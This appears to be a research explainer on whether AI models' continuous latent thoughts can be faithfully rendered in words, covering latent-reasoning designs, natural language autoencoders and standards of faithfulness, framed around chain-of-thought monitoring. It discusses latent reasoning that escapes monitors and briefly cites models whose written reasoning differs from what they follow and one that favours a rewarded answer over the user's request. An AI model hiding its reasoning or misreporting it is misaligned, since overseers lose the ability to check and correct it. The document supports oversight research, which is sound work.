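# Can the Continuous Latent Thoughts of AI Models Be Faithfully Put into Words?

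## What is a continuous latent thought, and why ask whether words can render it?

A continuous latent thought is a vector (a long list of numbers) that an AI language model computes partway through a problem and takes back in as the next step of its reasoning, without first turning it into a word. Most reasoning models instead write out their steps as text that a person can read before they answer. A latent thought leaves no such text. Since 2024, researchers have built a number of models that reason with latent thoughts, most of them small, so people who supervise AI systems by reading their reasoning now have a practical interest in whether any text could faithfully state what such a vector represents.

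### From text to hidden states, and back to one word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words ("word" here means either). It stores one vector, called an embedding, for each token in its fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that researchers still use for many experiments of this kind, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and each embedding in its smallest version has 768 numbers.

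The model looks up the embedding of each word in a text and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. At every position, each layer computes a new vector from the old one and the vectors at earlier positions. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state, or activation. Nobody assigns meanings to its numbers. Training adjusts the layers until the model predicts text well, and a hidden state comes to represent whatever the later layers use it for.

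At the top of the stack the model has to produce a word. It multiplies the last hidden state, $h_t$, by a matrix $W$ that has one row for each word in the vocabulary, which gives every word a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next word}) = \text{softmax}(W h_t)$$

The software picks one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. That single word can pass on only a little of what the vector can hold. Choosing one word among 50,257 carries less than 16 bits of information, whereas the vector's 768 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, take up 12,288 bits. That is only storage space, and the model may use far less of it. The gap also doesn't settle whether the vector can be translated into words, because a description of it could run to many words.

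When the model processes later positions, it can still use the hidden states that each layer computed at earlier ones, so the information that the chosen word leaves out is not entirely lost. But in an ordinary model, information moves only upwards through the layers and forwards through the text, so only the chosen word passes from the top layer back to the bottom.

That restriction explains why written reasoning helps. A stack of 100 layers allows 100 steps of processing in sequence, however hard the problem. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), an explainer for the AI newsletter Transformer, describes written reasoning as a scratchpad that gets around this limit. The model does the first part of the problem, writes down the intermediate result, and reads it back in as input for the next part. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is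 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and then add the two. This text is the chain of thought, and on a hard enough problem it is part of the computation, because the model could not reach the answer without it.

Reasoning in words is also convenient for an overseer, a person or automated system that checks it for errors or bad intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, calls this a unique opportunity for safety. It also warns that the opportunity may be fragile, and asks developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. The designs below are examples of such decisions.

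### Four ways around the word

The design that gave the field much of its vocabulary is Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their complaint about written reasoning is that a model spends nearly the same computation on every word, although most words in a chain of thought only keep the prose fluent and a few require difficult planning. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which the human language network stayed largely inactive during various reasoning tasks. Ideally, they write, a model would reason free of language and translate its findings only when necessary. (Findings are conclusions. Whether the steps in between would translate is a separate matter.)

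The change to the model is small. A special marker after the question switches it into latent mode. The model computes $h_t$ as before, but instead of choosing a word, it takes $h_t$ itself as the next input in place of a word's embedding, which works because the two vectors have the same length. It repeats this for a set number of steps, and a second marker returns it to ordinary text. Hao and colleagues also tried a classifier that decides when to stop, found that it worked about as well, and kept the fixed number for simplicity.

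A model has to learn to use such inputs. Hao and colleagues first train the model normally on problems with written solutions. They then replace the first written step of each solution with one or more latent thoughts, train again, replace the second step, and so on. This took six stages for GPT-2 on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles they built with solutions of up to six steps.

The training procedure scores the model only on the text that comes after the latent thoughts. As Hao and colleagues note, this rewards a latent thought for helping to predict the rest of the solution, not for restating the sentence it replaced, so we can't treat the deleted sentence as a translation of the vector. On ProsQA, the trained model did better than one that wrote out its reasoning, which they attribute to latent thoughts that hold several possible next steps at once. They add that a latent thought "is not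 intended to be mapped back to language space", though anyone can still apply the softmax formula to it and see which words get the highest probability.

CODI, which Zhenyi Shen and colleagues published in 2025, keeps the loop but changes the training. One model serves as both teacher and student. The teacher gets the question with a written chain of thought and learns to produce both the chain and the answer. The student gets only the question, runs through a series of latent thoughts (each passes through a small extra network before it re-enters the model), and learns to produce the answer. Training also pushes the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at a single position, just before the answer begins. The student must therefore reach roughly the state it would be in if it had read the written reasoning, though training doesn't specify the steps in between. The link to text is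 tighter than in Coconut, but it applies only at the end of the reasoning, and no individual latent thought is trained to match a sentence.

Soft Thinking, from Zhen Zhang and colleagues in the same year, needs no training at all. The model computes its probabilities for the next word in the usual way but does not pick one. It takes the average of all the word embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, and feeds that in:

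$$\text{next input} = \sum_{v} p(v)\, e(v)$$

where $e(v)$ is the embedding of word $v$. If the model gives "add" a probability of 0.6, "multiply" 0.3 and "subtract" 0.1, the next input is six parts "add", three parts "multiply" and one part "subtract". Since the model never met such blends in training, the method watches for a run of steps at which the model is nearly certain of the next word, and ends the latent phase there. Among these designs Soft Thinking looks like the easiest case for a translator. Its inputs come with a recipe, a list of words and weights that anyone can print. The recipe gives the ingredients, however, and a reader would still have to learn what the layers do with the mixture. For a Coconut or CODI vector there is no recipe to begin with.

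A recurrent-depth model, also called a looped transformer, instead runs some of its layers several times before it produces each word. A September 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that sends the output of layer 3 back into layer 2, so that the data go through those two layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, which makes eight layers of processing from four layers of stored weights. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes a real case, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs the same 22 layers twice and so behaves as if it had 44. Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter research model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, ran its middle block of layers an average of 32 times per word during training.

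The vector that re-enters the loop is also a latent thought, but the loop runs at a single position in the text and ends in a word, whereas Coconut can produce latent thoughts at many consecutive positions with no word between them. A model with few loops differs little from an ordinary one. Nanbeige's state after its first pass is 22 layers into a 44-layer computation, as is the state at layer 22 of an ordinary 44-layer model, which nobody calls a latent thought. Research on putting ordinary hidden states into words is therefore somewhat relevant to latent thoughts, and more so to the looped kind than to Coconut's.

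### The Astra report

Recurrent depth came to wide attention on 1 September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology publication, cited an unnamed source in reporting that OpenAI had used it in GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released two days later. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step…*, reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might copy the technique and extend it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of computation in the company's present models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Astral Codex Ten explains that oversight depends on how many layers of processing fit between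 one written word and the next, and little on whether those layers are new or repeated. Pachocki's reply is therefore a reasonable answer to the fear that Astra thinks at length in vectors, but it covers only present models, and outsiders can't convert the ratio into a number of layers because OpenAI has never disclosed how many GPT-4 has.

Astra still writes a chain of thought. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, the company's reasoning models produce a long one before they respond. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in October 2026 that Astra can often answer easier problems directly but needs written steps for harder ones, though fewer than earlier models did. It is less certain that Astra is a looped transformer. Pachocki did not deny the looping, and Kahn reports OpenAI researchers as saying that the company had limited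 it to keep the reasoning legible, which comes close to confirmation. Pachocki promised more details later. In November, he and fourteen co-authors reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that "some architectural changes" improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but their summary does not specify which changes. A month later, draganover still wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer. OpenAI's own tests do suggest that its models are becoming harder to monitor through their chains of thought, both in the Astra card and in the November 2026 card for GPT-6.2, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes on his Substack, thezvi.

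So the public evidence suggests that Astra loops a modest amount between written words. Only research models have so far been shown to reason for long stretches without any words.

### Existence, discovery and self-report

Commentary on latent reasoning often conflates different claims. Astral Codex Ten gives the start of an imaginary thought, "(0.4, 0.1, 5, 0.443, …", and says that we do not know how to read such thoughts. Hashim describes "neuralese", the popular name for such reasoning, as something humans cannot reliably understand. Hao and colleagues write that they did not intend their latent thoughts to be translated. All three claims could be true of a vector whose content can be stated accurately in English.

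A rendering is a text meant to state what a latent thought contains. The question is whether any rendering exists, even one nobody has written yet, whose claims are true of the vector and its role in the model's reasoning.

Discovery concerns whether a researcher, a software tool or a second model trained for the job can actually produce that text, and whether anyone can check it. One rendering that passes a sound check shows that such a text exists for that state, while a failure may only show that the tool was weak. No one can read the Linear A tablets of Minoan Crete, for example, but scholars do not conclude that their contents are untranslatable. Failure is stronger evidence when a method that works well on comparable states repeatedly fails on one particular kind.

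Self-report raises a separate question, which is whether the model can say, when asked, what its own latent thought contained. To do this, it would need some internal route from that state to its output, and training to use that route truthfully. Coconut's training doesn't teach this, because it never asks the model to describe a latent thought. Even models that reason in text are unreliable at reporting their reasoning. Hao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model wrote one line of reasoning but may have followed another. A model could therefore fail to describe a state that an outside reader describes correctly, or give a fluent description that nothing in the state supports.

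This report asks whether faithful verbal renderings of latent thoughts exist. It considers how to find them only where a method's success or failure is evidence about whether they exist, and it mostly leaves out models' reports of their own thoughts. Asking about existence first matters to an overseer. If faithful renderings exist but nobody has found them, better tools could find them and are worth funding. If some latent thoughts have no faithful rendering, no tool will produce one, and the overseer can only press developers to keep the reasoning in text or rely on checks that don't involve reading it.

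A continuous latent thought can trivially be put into words. Someone could write "the first number is 0.4, the second is 0.1" and continue to the 768th. This description would be accurate but useless to an overseer who wants to know what the model is considering, so the question is only meaningful once we specify what the reader needs to learn from the description.

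## What would make a rendering faithful, and what would make it complete?

Reciting the 768 numbers loses nothing, because a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, and any number stored that way has an exact decimal form. If a rendering only had to preserve information, every latent thought could be put into words this way.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) use encryption to illustrate how a text can preserve information and still be useless to its reader. An intercepted message in cipher carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But an analyst who can't break the cipher predicts those plans no better with the message than without it. A human reader can't interpret the digits of a latent thought either, so the question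 is whether the thought can be put into a text that someone with limited time and knowledge could understand.

Researchers have used or proposed at least five standards for judging a rendering, which we can call truth, reconstruction, substitution, shared belief and question answering. The same rendering often meets some of these standards but not others.

### An example with three routes

Suppose that a model is planning a journey, and that one of its latent thoughts weights three routes: A at 0.5, B at 0.3 and C at 0.2. The weights mean that if the model had to commit at this point, it would take A half the time, B three times in ten and C twice in ten. (In practice someone would have to establish this by experiment.) Four possible renderings are:

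- "A", which a reader takes to mean that the model has settled on A.
- "Probably A, possibly B", which a reader takes to mean 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and nothing for C.
- The weighted list, "A 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.2".
- The raw numerals of the vector.

Total variation distance is a simple way to compare the weights in the state, $p$, with the weights that a reader takes from the text, $q$:

$$\text{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i-q_i|$$

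The measure runs from 0, for identical weights, to 1, for weights with no overlap. "A" is 0.5 away from the state, "probably A, possibly B" is 0.2 away, and the weighted list is at 0. A reader who can't interpret the numerals, and so gives each route a third, is 0.17 away. By this measure, "probably A, possibly B" leaves its reader slightly further from the state than no rendering at all, because it wrongly rules out C, though the reader does learn which route is ahead.

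### Truth

The most natural requirement is that every claim in a rendering be true of the state. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) treats truth as a relation between states and accounts of them. A state has many true accounts, any of which may also be true of many other states. Whatever follows from a true account is also true, so "the model is processing text" is a true account of any hidden state. A translator could fully meet the requirement by writing only that sentence every time.

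Denamganaï's remedy is to measure how much an account rules out:

$$I(c) = -\log \mu(c)$$

Here $\mu(c)$ is the share of all states that the account $c$ is true of. The empty sentence is true of every state, so it scores zero. With logarithms to base 2, an account that is true of one state in 1,024 scores 10 bits. The score penalises vagueness, but it doesn't favour accounts that a reader can understand, since a list of the state's raw numerals fits only that state and gets the highest possible score.

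Denamganaï distinguishes claims whose truth depends on the input text, claims whose truth depends on the hidden state, and claims about the whole computation, such as what the model plans to do. "The traveller wants to arrive by noon" may be true of the request but not of the state, if the latent thought no longer contains that detail. "Route A has the largest weight" is a claim about the thought itself, and "the model will switch to B or C if A closes" is a claim about its role. A faithful rendering has to be right about the thought and its role, so an accurate summary of the request is not enough.

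In this example, whether a rendering is true can depend on how the reader interprets it. "A" is false if it means that the model has settled on A, but true if it only names the leading route. "Probably A, possibly B" is true if it only ranks the routes, but false if it means that the odds are 0.7 to 0.3. The weighted list and the numerals are both true, though the numerals don't describe routes.

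### Reconstruction

An empty rendering fails at once if we require that someone could rebuild the state from the text. This test also needs no judge who already knows what the state means, which makes it convenient for training translators. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one model describes a hidden state in text and another turns the description back into a vector. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

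$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

In this formula, $h$ is the original state, $\hat h$ is its reconstruction, $\bar h$ is the average state, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many states. A score of 1 means exact recovery, and 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always returning the average state.

If the vector holds only the three route weights, each along its own axis, a reader who takes "A" literally rebuilds the state as (1, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. "Probably A, possibly B" gives an error of 0.08, and the weighted list and the numerals give none. If the model's states average a third for each route, a reader with no text could guess that average and have an error of about 0.05, so both short texts again do worse than no text.

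A trained reconstructor would probably do better with them. It would learn which states usually go with the word "A" and return something close to their average, which might resemble 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The score therefore depends on both the text and the reconstructor. The weighted list would lose its perfect score on a realistic vector, which also holds information about grammar, the request and much else. FVE weights all of this variation by its size, no matter how little it affects the choice of route.

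Reconstruction error can stay the same even when a text clearly narrows the possibilities. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) imagine a state that points left, right, up or down with equal probability. The text "It is horizontal" rules out half of the candidates. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess has the same expected error as it would with no text. They respond with a reconstructor that models the whole spread of states compatible with a text instead of guessing one.

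A text can also allow perfect reconstruction without describing the model's state. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that an NLA could simply repeat the passage the model was reading. A reconstructor with a copy of the model's layers could run the passage through them and arrive at the same state. For a latent thought, the equivalent would be "the third latent thought that this model produces on the following puzzle", followed by the puzzle. That description would be true, and anyone with the model could use it to recompute the vector, but an overseer would learn nothing from it about A, B or C.

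### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a general argument from this gap. They say that rebuilding a state from a text shows that the text contains enough information to identify the state, but not that the text's claims about the state are true.

A two-part description might say that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The part about vocabulary helps the reconstructor narrow down the possible vectors. An overseer wants to know the part about softening bad news, but the rebuilt vector may be just as accurate without it. Replacing that part with a falsehood, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, changes the score only to the extent that the new wording changes the rebuilt vector.

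Šekrst and Geld contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature that seemed to stand for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the feature had been mislabelled, the swap would probably have failed. A reconstruction score does not test a description in a comparable way. If an idealised reconstructor recovered only Texas, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" would score the same, although only the phrase about Dallas shows how the model got from the question to the answer.

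Experiments on existing NLAs mostly support the argument. NLA training normally begins with Claude's guesses about what a model might be thinking as it reads a passage. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an Alignment Forum post, Zhang and Turner asked for false guesses instead. After training, 99.3% of the resulting NLA's claims were still implausible as statements about the passage, yet its FVE was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an NLA that started from the normal guesses.

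This comparison is less stark than it sounds, since only 7.6% of the normal NLA's claims were plausible by the end, and both were built on one small model. But it suggests that the reconstructor gets much of its information from the last words of the passage. Claude almost always quoted those words correctly, even when told to make up everything else. When Zhang and Turner kept only the closing paragraph of each guess, which concerns those words, the NLA still reached 0.67.

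Denamganaï found a similar split. In all 320 comparisons, an NLA's reconstructor matched hidden states to their own accounts rather than to accounts of other conversations. When the alternative was the same account with one claim falsified, it matched them to the original only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The test assumed that the original accounts were true. Any errors in them would have pulled the result towards chance, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

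Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested 1,517 specific claims by replacing each with a false alternative, and detected an effect on the reconstruction for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound because the test was not very sensitive.

Whether a claim is true does affect the reconstruction score a little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and found that losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more, on average, than losing a false one, though the trend was too noisy to verify individual claims. Šekrst and Geld observe that all of those claims were about the input text. The test therefore doesn't show whether the same is true of claims about what a state is for.

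### Substitution, and what editing a text adds

An experimenter who cares about what a state does can put the rebuilt vector back into the model in place of the original. The rendering passes if the model then behaves in nearly the same way:

$$\text{TV}\big(p(y\mid h,i),\; p(y\mid \hat h,i)\big)\le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in a stated set}$$

Here $y$ is the model's behaviour, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance, and $i$ is an intervention, such as a change to the problem or to another part of the model. Doing nothing also counts as an intervention.

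The rest of the set matters because different states can produce the same behaviour in a single situation. Suppose that the model always takes its leading route. A state rebuilt from "A" then leads to the same choice as the original, and passes. If the experimenter closes route A, the original state still has B and C, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 if the model rescales them. The state rebuilt from "probably A, possibly B" has only B left, so the gap between its weights and the original's grows from 0.2 to 0.4. The state rebuilt from "A" has no routes left.

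The substitution standard tests only the vector reconstructed from the text, so a rendering can pass even if its English meaning is wrong. A translator and a reconstructor trained together could come to use "C" for the state with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model would behave exactly as before, but any English speaker who read the rendering would misunderstand the state it describes.

Dingeto observed such private codes in all five standard training runs of toy models trained on synthetic text, where the true content of each state was known. The reconstruction depended on a share of between 0.53 and 0.89 of the claims that carried codes. With a reconstructor that had never trained with the translator, that share fell to between 0.08 and 0.23, but the reconstruction still depended on the true claims.

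Larger NLAs have shown little sign of this so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, accuracy fell only slightly. But private codes have been shown to be possible in small systems, which is a reason to test English meanings directly.

Editing the NLA's description of a model's state provides the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the first line of a couplet, where the description suggested that the model planned to rhyme on "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They added the difference between the vectors to the model's state. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house".

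In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edited word was not part of the answer, so the edit must have done more than make the model likely to repeat that word.

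Šekrst and Geld accept these results but draw a weaker conclusion from them. In their view, the new word directs the reconstructor to a different region of the space of possible vectors, and the model's response shows that this region affects its choice. It remains open whether the state is a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or only a tendency towards certain outputs. They add that the evidence came from steering the model and observing its response, and that a word that led to the right region but described it wrongly would have had an equally high reconstruction score.

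They are right about the score, but the reply doesn't depend on it. We can use an edit's English meaning to predict how the model's behaviour should change. A false description would often lead us to predict the wrong change, so a correct prediction is independent evidence for the description. When two descriptions lead to the same prediction, further experiments can often distinguish them. For example, if the prompt later reverses the reward rule, a belief about rewards should change, but a mere preference for even numbers need not.

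Šekrst and Geld propose a check along these lines. An experimenter edits a claim about a state's role and marks the claim as unverified if the reconstruction doesn't change. If it does change, the experimenter steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compares the model's behaviour with the claim. For the weighted list, one could swap the figures for A and C and see whether the model now takes C about half the time.

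### Shared belief

Translators between human languages look for words that will leave the new listener believing what the original listener would have believed, usually without rebuilding anyone's brain state. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) used this idea to define translation for agents that cooperate by sending each other vectors. In one of their games, two simulated cars that cannot see each other must cross the same junction without colliding.

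A message $z$ changes what a listener should believe about the speaker's situation, $x_a$, given what the listener can see, $x_b$. Andreas and colleagues write this belief as a probability distribution, $\beta(z,x_b)=p(x_a\mid z,x_b)$. The quality of a phrase $z'$ as a translation of the vector $z$ is then

$$q(z,z')=\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\beta(z,X_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(z',X_b)\big)\,\big|\,z,z'\big]$$

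where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical. The best translation is the phrase with the lowest $q$.

Andreas and colleagues also considered matching the listener's actions instead of beliefs, and they give an example in which the two aims conflict. One language has a separate name for each of three shapes, and the other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the speaker's shape. For a large hexagon, "many" gives the listener the most accurate belief, but only "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents, and a translator that aims at the right action may have to mislead.

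They also proved that matching beliefs limits how much reward a listener can lose. In a simplified game with rewards between 0 and 1, a listener who acts rationally on a translation with $q \le D$ loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ of expected reward. The proof uses total variation distance, and the loss is at most twice that distance. If the beliefs are about the model's route, a reader who acts rationally on "probably A, possibly B" loses at most 0.4. For "A", the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss in this game can be larger.

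The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes both texts much more heavily. It is infinite whenever a rendering gives zero probability to something the original allows, as both texts do for C. If a vague sense that the text might not cover everything led the reader of "probably A, possibly B" to move 0.01 of probability from A to C, the divergence would fall to about 0.44.

The lowest available $q$ may still be high. In the driving game, a simulated human listener read translated messages and had to identify which of two situations the speaker was in. It was right 57% of the time with belief-matched translations and 50% with random ones. The agents scored 85% on their own messages. Andreas and colleagues chose translations from phrases that people had used in the same game, so a better English phrase may exist outside that set.

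For a latent thought, the intended receiver is the rest of the same model. Andreas and colleagues suggest that their framework could extend to any system in which one network encodes information for another, but applying their definition unchanged creates a problem. The definition concerns a listener's beliefs about the speaker's situation, which for a latent thought is the puzzle. If different puzzles produce different vectors, quoting the puzzle gives a listener the same belief as the vector would, and $q$ is zero. A rendering can therefore meet the standard while leaving out the routes entirely. To prevent this, the definition has to specify which beliefs matter, such as beliefs about what the model will do next.

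### Question answering

The question-answering standard makes that choice explicit. It asks whether a reader of stated ability can answer every question in a stated set from the text as well as the state itself would allow. Xu and colleagues provide a suitable measure, which they call predictive V-information and others call usable information:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

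$Y$ is the answer to a question, $X$ is the evidence the reader has, and $\mathcal V$ is the set of prediction methods the reader can use. $H_{\mathcal V}$ is the reader's average surprise at the answer when using the best of those methods, calculated first without $X$ and then with it. For an analyst who can't break a cipher, an encrypted message contains almost no usable information. Decrypting the message creates usable information, although it adds no information in Shannon's sense.

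A rendering $T$ of a state $H$ is then complete for a set of questions $Q$ if

$$I_{\mathcal V}(T\to Y)\ \ge\ I_{\mathcal U}(H\to Y)-\varepsilon \quad \text{for every } Y \text{ in } Q$$

The set $\mathcal U$ contains the methods we allow for extracting answers from the state itself. It must include methods stronger than a person looking at the numbers, because otherwise the right-hand side would be about zero and any text would pass.

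The FVE is a special case of usable information in which the reader predicts the coordinates of a vector and can use only linear methods with a fixed amount of error. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version that suits oversight better. It counts only what a source adds to what the reader already has. An overseer, for example, might already have the puzzle and the model's final answer.

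The measure also has a version for single cases. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that this value can be negative, which means the reader would have done better to ignore the input. In the example, "probably A, possibly B" would have a negative value if the model went on to take C.

Experiments by Bazzani and Mossing show this dependence on the reader. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to infer the age group of a blogger, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. It usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own hidden states than from the document. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, did far better than Qwen from the document alone, so it had less to gain from the same descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing also found that long training made the descriptions less useful for dating books, even though reconstruction kept improving.

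A rendering can do well on a set of questions and still contain many falsehoods. In an example from Lek and colleagues, a passage says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and gives the performer's real name, but an NLA's description supplied three invented names instead. A reader of the description could correctly answer that the passage was about a person's real name, but would be wrong about what the name was. Because this standard misses any error the questions don't cover, it cannot replace the requirement that a rendering be true.

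The choice of questions is the other weak point, because an overseer may not know in advance what to ask. In the routes example, suppose the questions are which route is ahead, whether C is still possible, what the model would do if A closed, and why A is ahead. The weighted list answers the first three but not the fourth, so it would count as complete only if the overseer left out the fourth question.

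| Standard | "A" | "Probably A, possibly B" | Weighted list | Raw numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | False as a settled choice | False as odds, true as a ranking | True | True, but no claim about routes |
| Reconstruction (squared error, if the vector holds only the weights) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| Substitution (gap with A open, then closed) | 0.5, then no fallback | 0.2, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
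| Shared belief about the route (total variation distance) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.17 for a reader who assumes equal thirds |
| Question answering (four questions) | One | One, and part of another | Three | None for an unaided person |

### Complete for whom, and for what?

An actual translator's score also depends on the standard chosen. *Neural Babel* trained one small network to send another a vector of 12 numbers that conveyed a rule for selecting objects, such as "red and circle". The paper then trained a translator to put the vector into words. The translator's output matched the original rule 38% of the time. The same outputs score 43% if any rule that selects the same objects counts as correct, and 51% if a rule may also select some wrong objects.

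Once we fix what the words of a rendering mean, its claims about the latent state and its role in the model's computation are true or false, and interventions can help to show which. Completeness, however, depends on the reader, because a standard that ignores the reader can't distinguish a useful description from a list of the state's numerical values. So anyone who claims that a rendering is complete has to specify the reader, the purpose and how much error is acceptable.

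"A" is complete for a reader who only needs to know which route to clear first. "Probably A, possibly B" is much closer to the state, but it is incomplete for an overseer who has to make sure that the model never takes C, because it omits C. If the overseer accepts an error of 0.25 in the weights, the phrase is complete enough while all the routes are open, but not when A closes. Anyone who argues that latent thoughts have no complete rendering must therefore specify the reader, purpose and tolerance, since the numerals are already complete for a reader with a copy of the model and unlimited time.

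## Can a sentence hold several alternatives at once, each with its own weight?

A vector can store much more information than a word, and some people see this as a reason to doubt that words can express a latent thought. The gap is already wide in GPT-2 and is wider in larger models. In a model whose hidden states contain 4,096 numbers, each stored at 16 bits, a single state takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits, so the state has room for nearly 4,000 times as much.

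*AI 2027*, a scenario of AI progress published in April 2025, also estimates the ratio. It gives the same 16.6 bits for a word, about the size of a single number in the vector, and notes that the vectors passed between layers contain thousands of such numbers. It says a model that fed these vectors back to its early layers would be "potentially transmitting over 1,000 times more information", which is reasonable as a maximum. It also says people would probably find the vectors hard to interpret, which may be true but doesn't follow from the ratio.

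### Capacity, use and length

Training puts little pressure on a model to use all the space in its vectors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) offers a proof that Coconut's training amounts to a known compression problem, the conditional information bottleneck. The model has to compress the steps so far into one vector, keeping only what helps predict the remaining steps. A perfect solution would hold nothing else, but the proof concerns the goal of training, and a real state may also contain information that no later step uses. An overseer doesn't need that extra information to follow the reasoning.

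*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) is more favourable to the capacity argument. It describes written reasoning as a lossy compression of an underlying thought process, because every step has to pass through a finite vocabulary, and it treats the difference between text and latent thoughts as one of bandwidth. But bandwidth is only an upper limit, and the limit for text rises with every word. A chain of $N$ words from a vocabulary of size $V$ can carry up to $N\log_2 V$ bits. At 16.6 bits a word, a text of about 3,950 words, or some eight pages, matches the vector's 65,536 bits. Real English would need several times as many words, since grammar and sense rule out most words at most points, but a long report could still carry that much information.

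*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about reasoning in text, using a simplified model of how much information a language model can move from one part of its text to another. For any problem that a computer can decide, a language model that writes enough steps needs to move only a constant amount of information at each step. For some problems, the number of steps has to grow at least in proportion to the size of the input. Limiting the information moved at each step therefore slows reasoning down but doesn't make any of these problems unsolvable.

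Comparing a vector with a word also overstates the vector's advantage, because a model that reasons in text can still look up the stored vectors behind its earlier words, as a comment on the LessWrong post *On recent results in LLM latent reasoning* points out. The words of an ordinary chain of thought therefore already leave out much of what the model has computed, and overseers still find them useful.

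The capacity argument does show where a written chain of thought loses its alternatives. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post, explains that a model compresses its state into probabilities for the next word, then loses more information when it picks one word. The alternatives are still there in the probabilities and disappear with the pick. But anyone can print the probabilities as text. In principle, this text may lose almost nothing, because 100,000 probabilities computed from only 4,096 numbers will generally determine those numbers if the probabilities are printed precisely enough. Nobody could usefully read such a table, but it shows that the alternatives are lost because the model writes only one word, and that a longer text could keep them.

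### A search carried in one vector

The case of superposed alternatives that theorists understand best is a puzzle about directed graphs, which are sets of points (nodes) joined by one-way links (edges). The model reads a list of edges, a start node and two candidate destinations. Exactly one destination is reachable from the start by following edges, and the model has to identify it.

Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a transformer with only two layers can solve this puzzle with latent thoughts. In their construction, every node has its own word in the vocabulary, and the latent thought after $c$ steps is

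$$t_c=\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v\in V_c}u_v$$

Here $V_c$ is the set of nodes reachable from the start within $c$ steps, $|V_c|$ is the number of nodes in that set, and $u_v$ is the embedding of node $v$. The thought is an equally weighted sum of the node embeddings. Dividing by the square root keeps the vector's length at 1.

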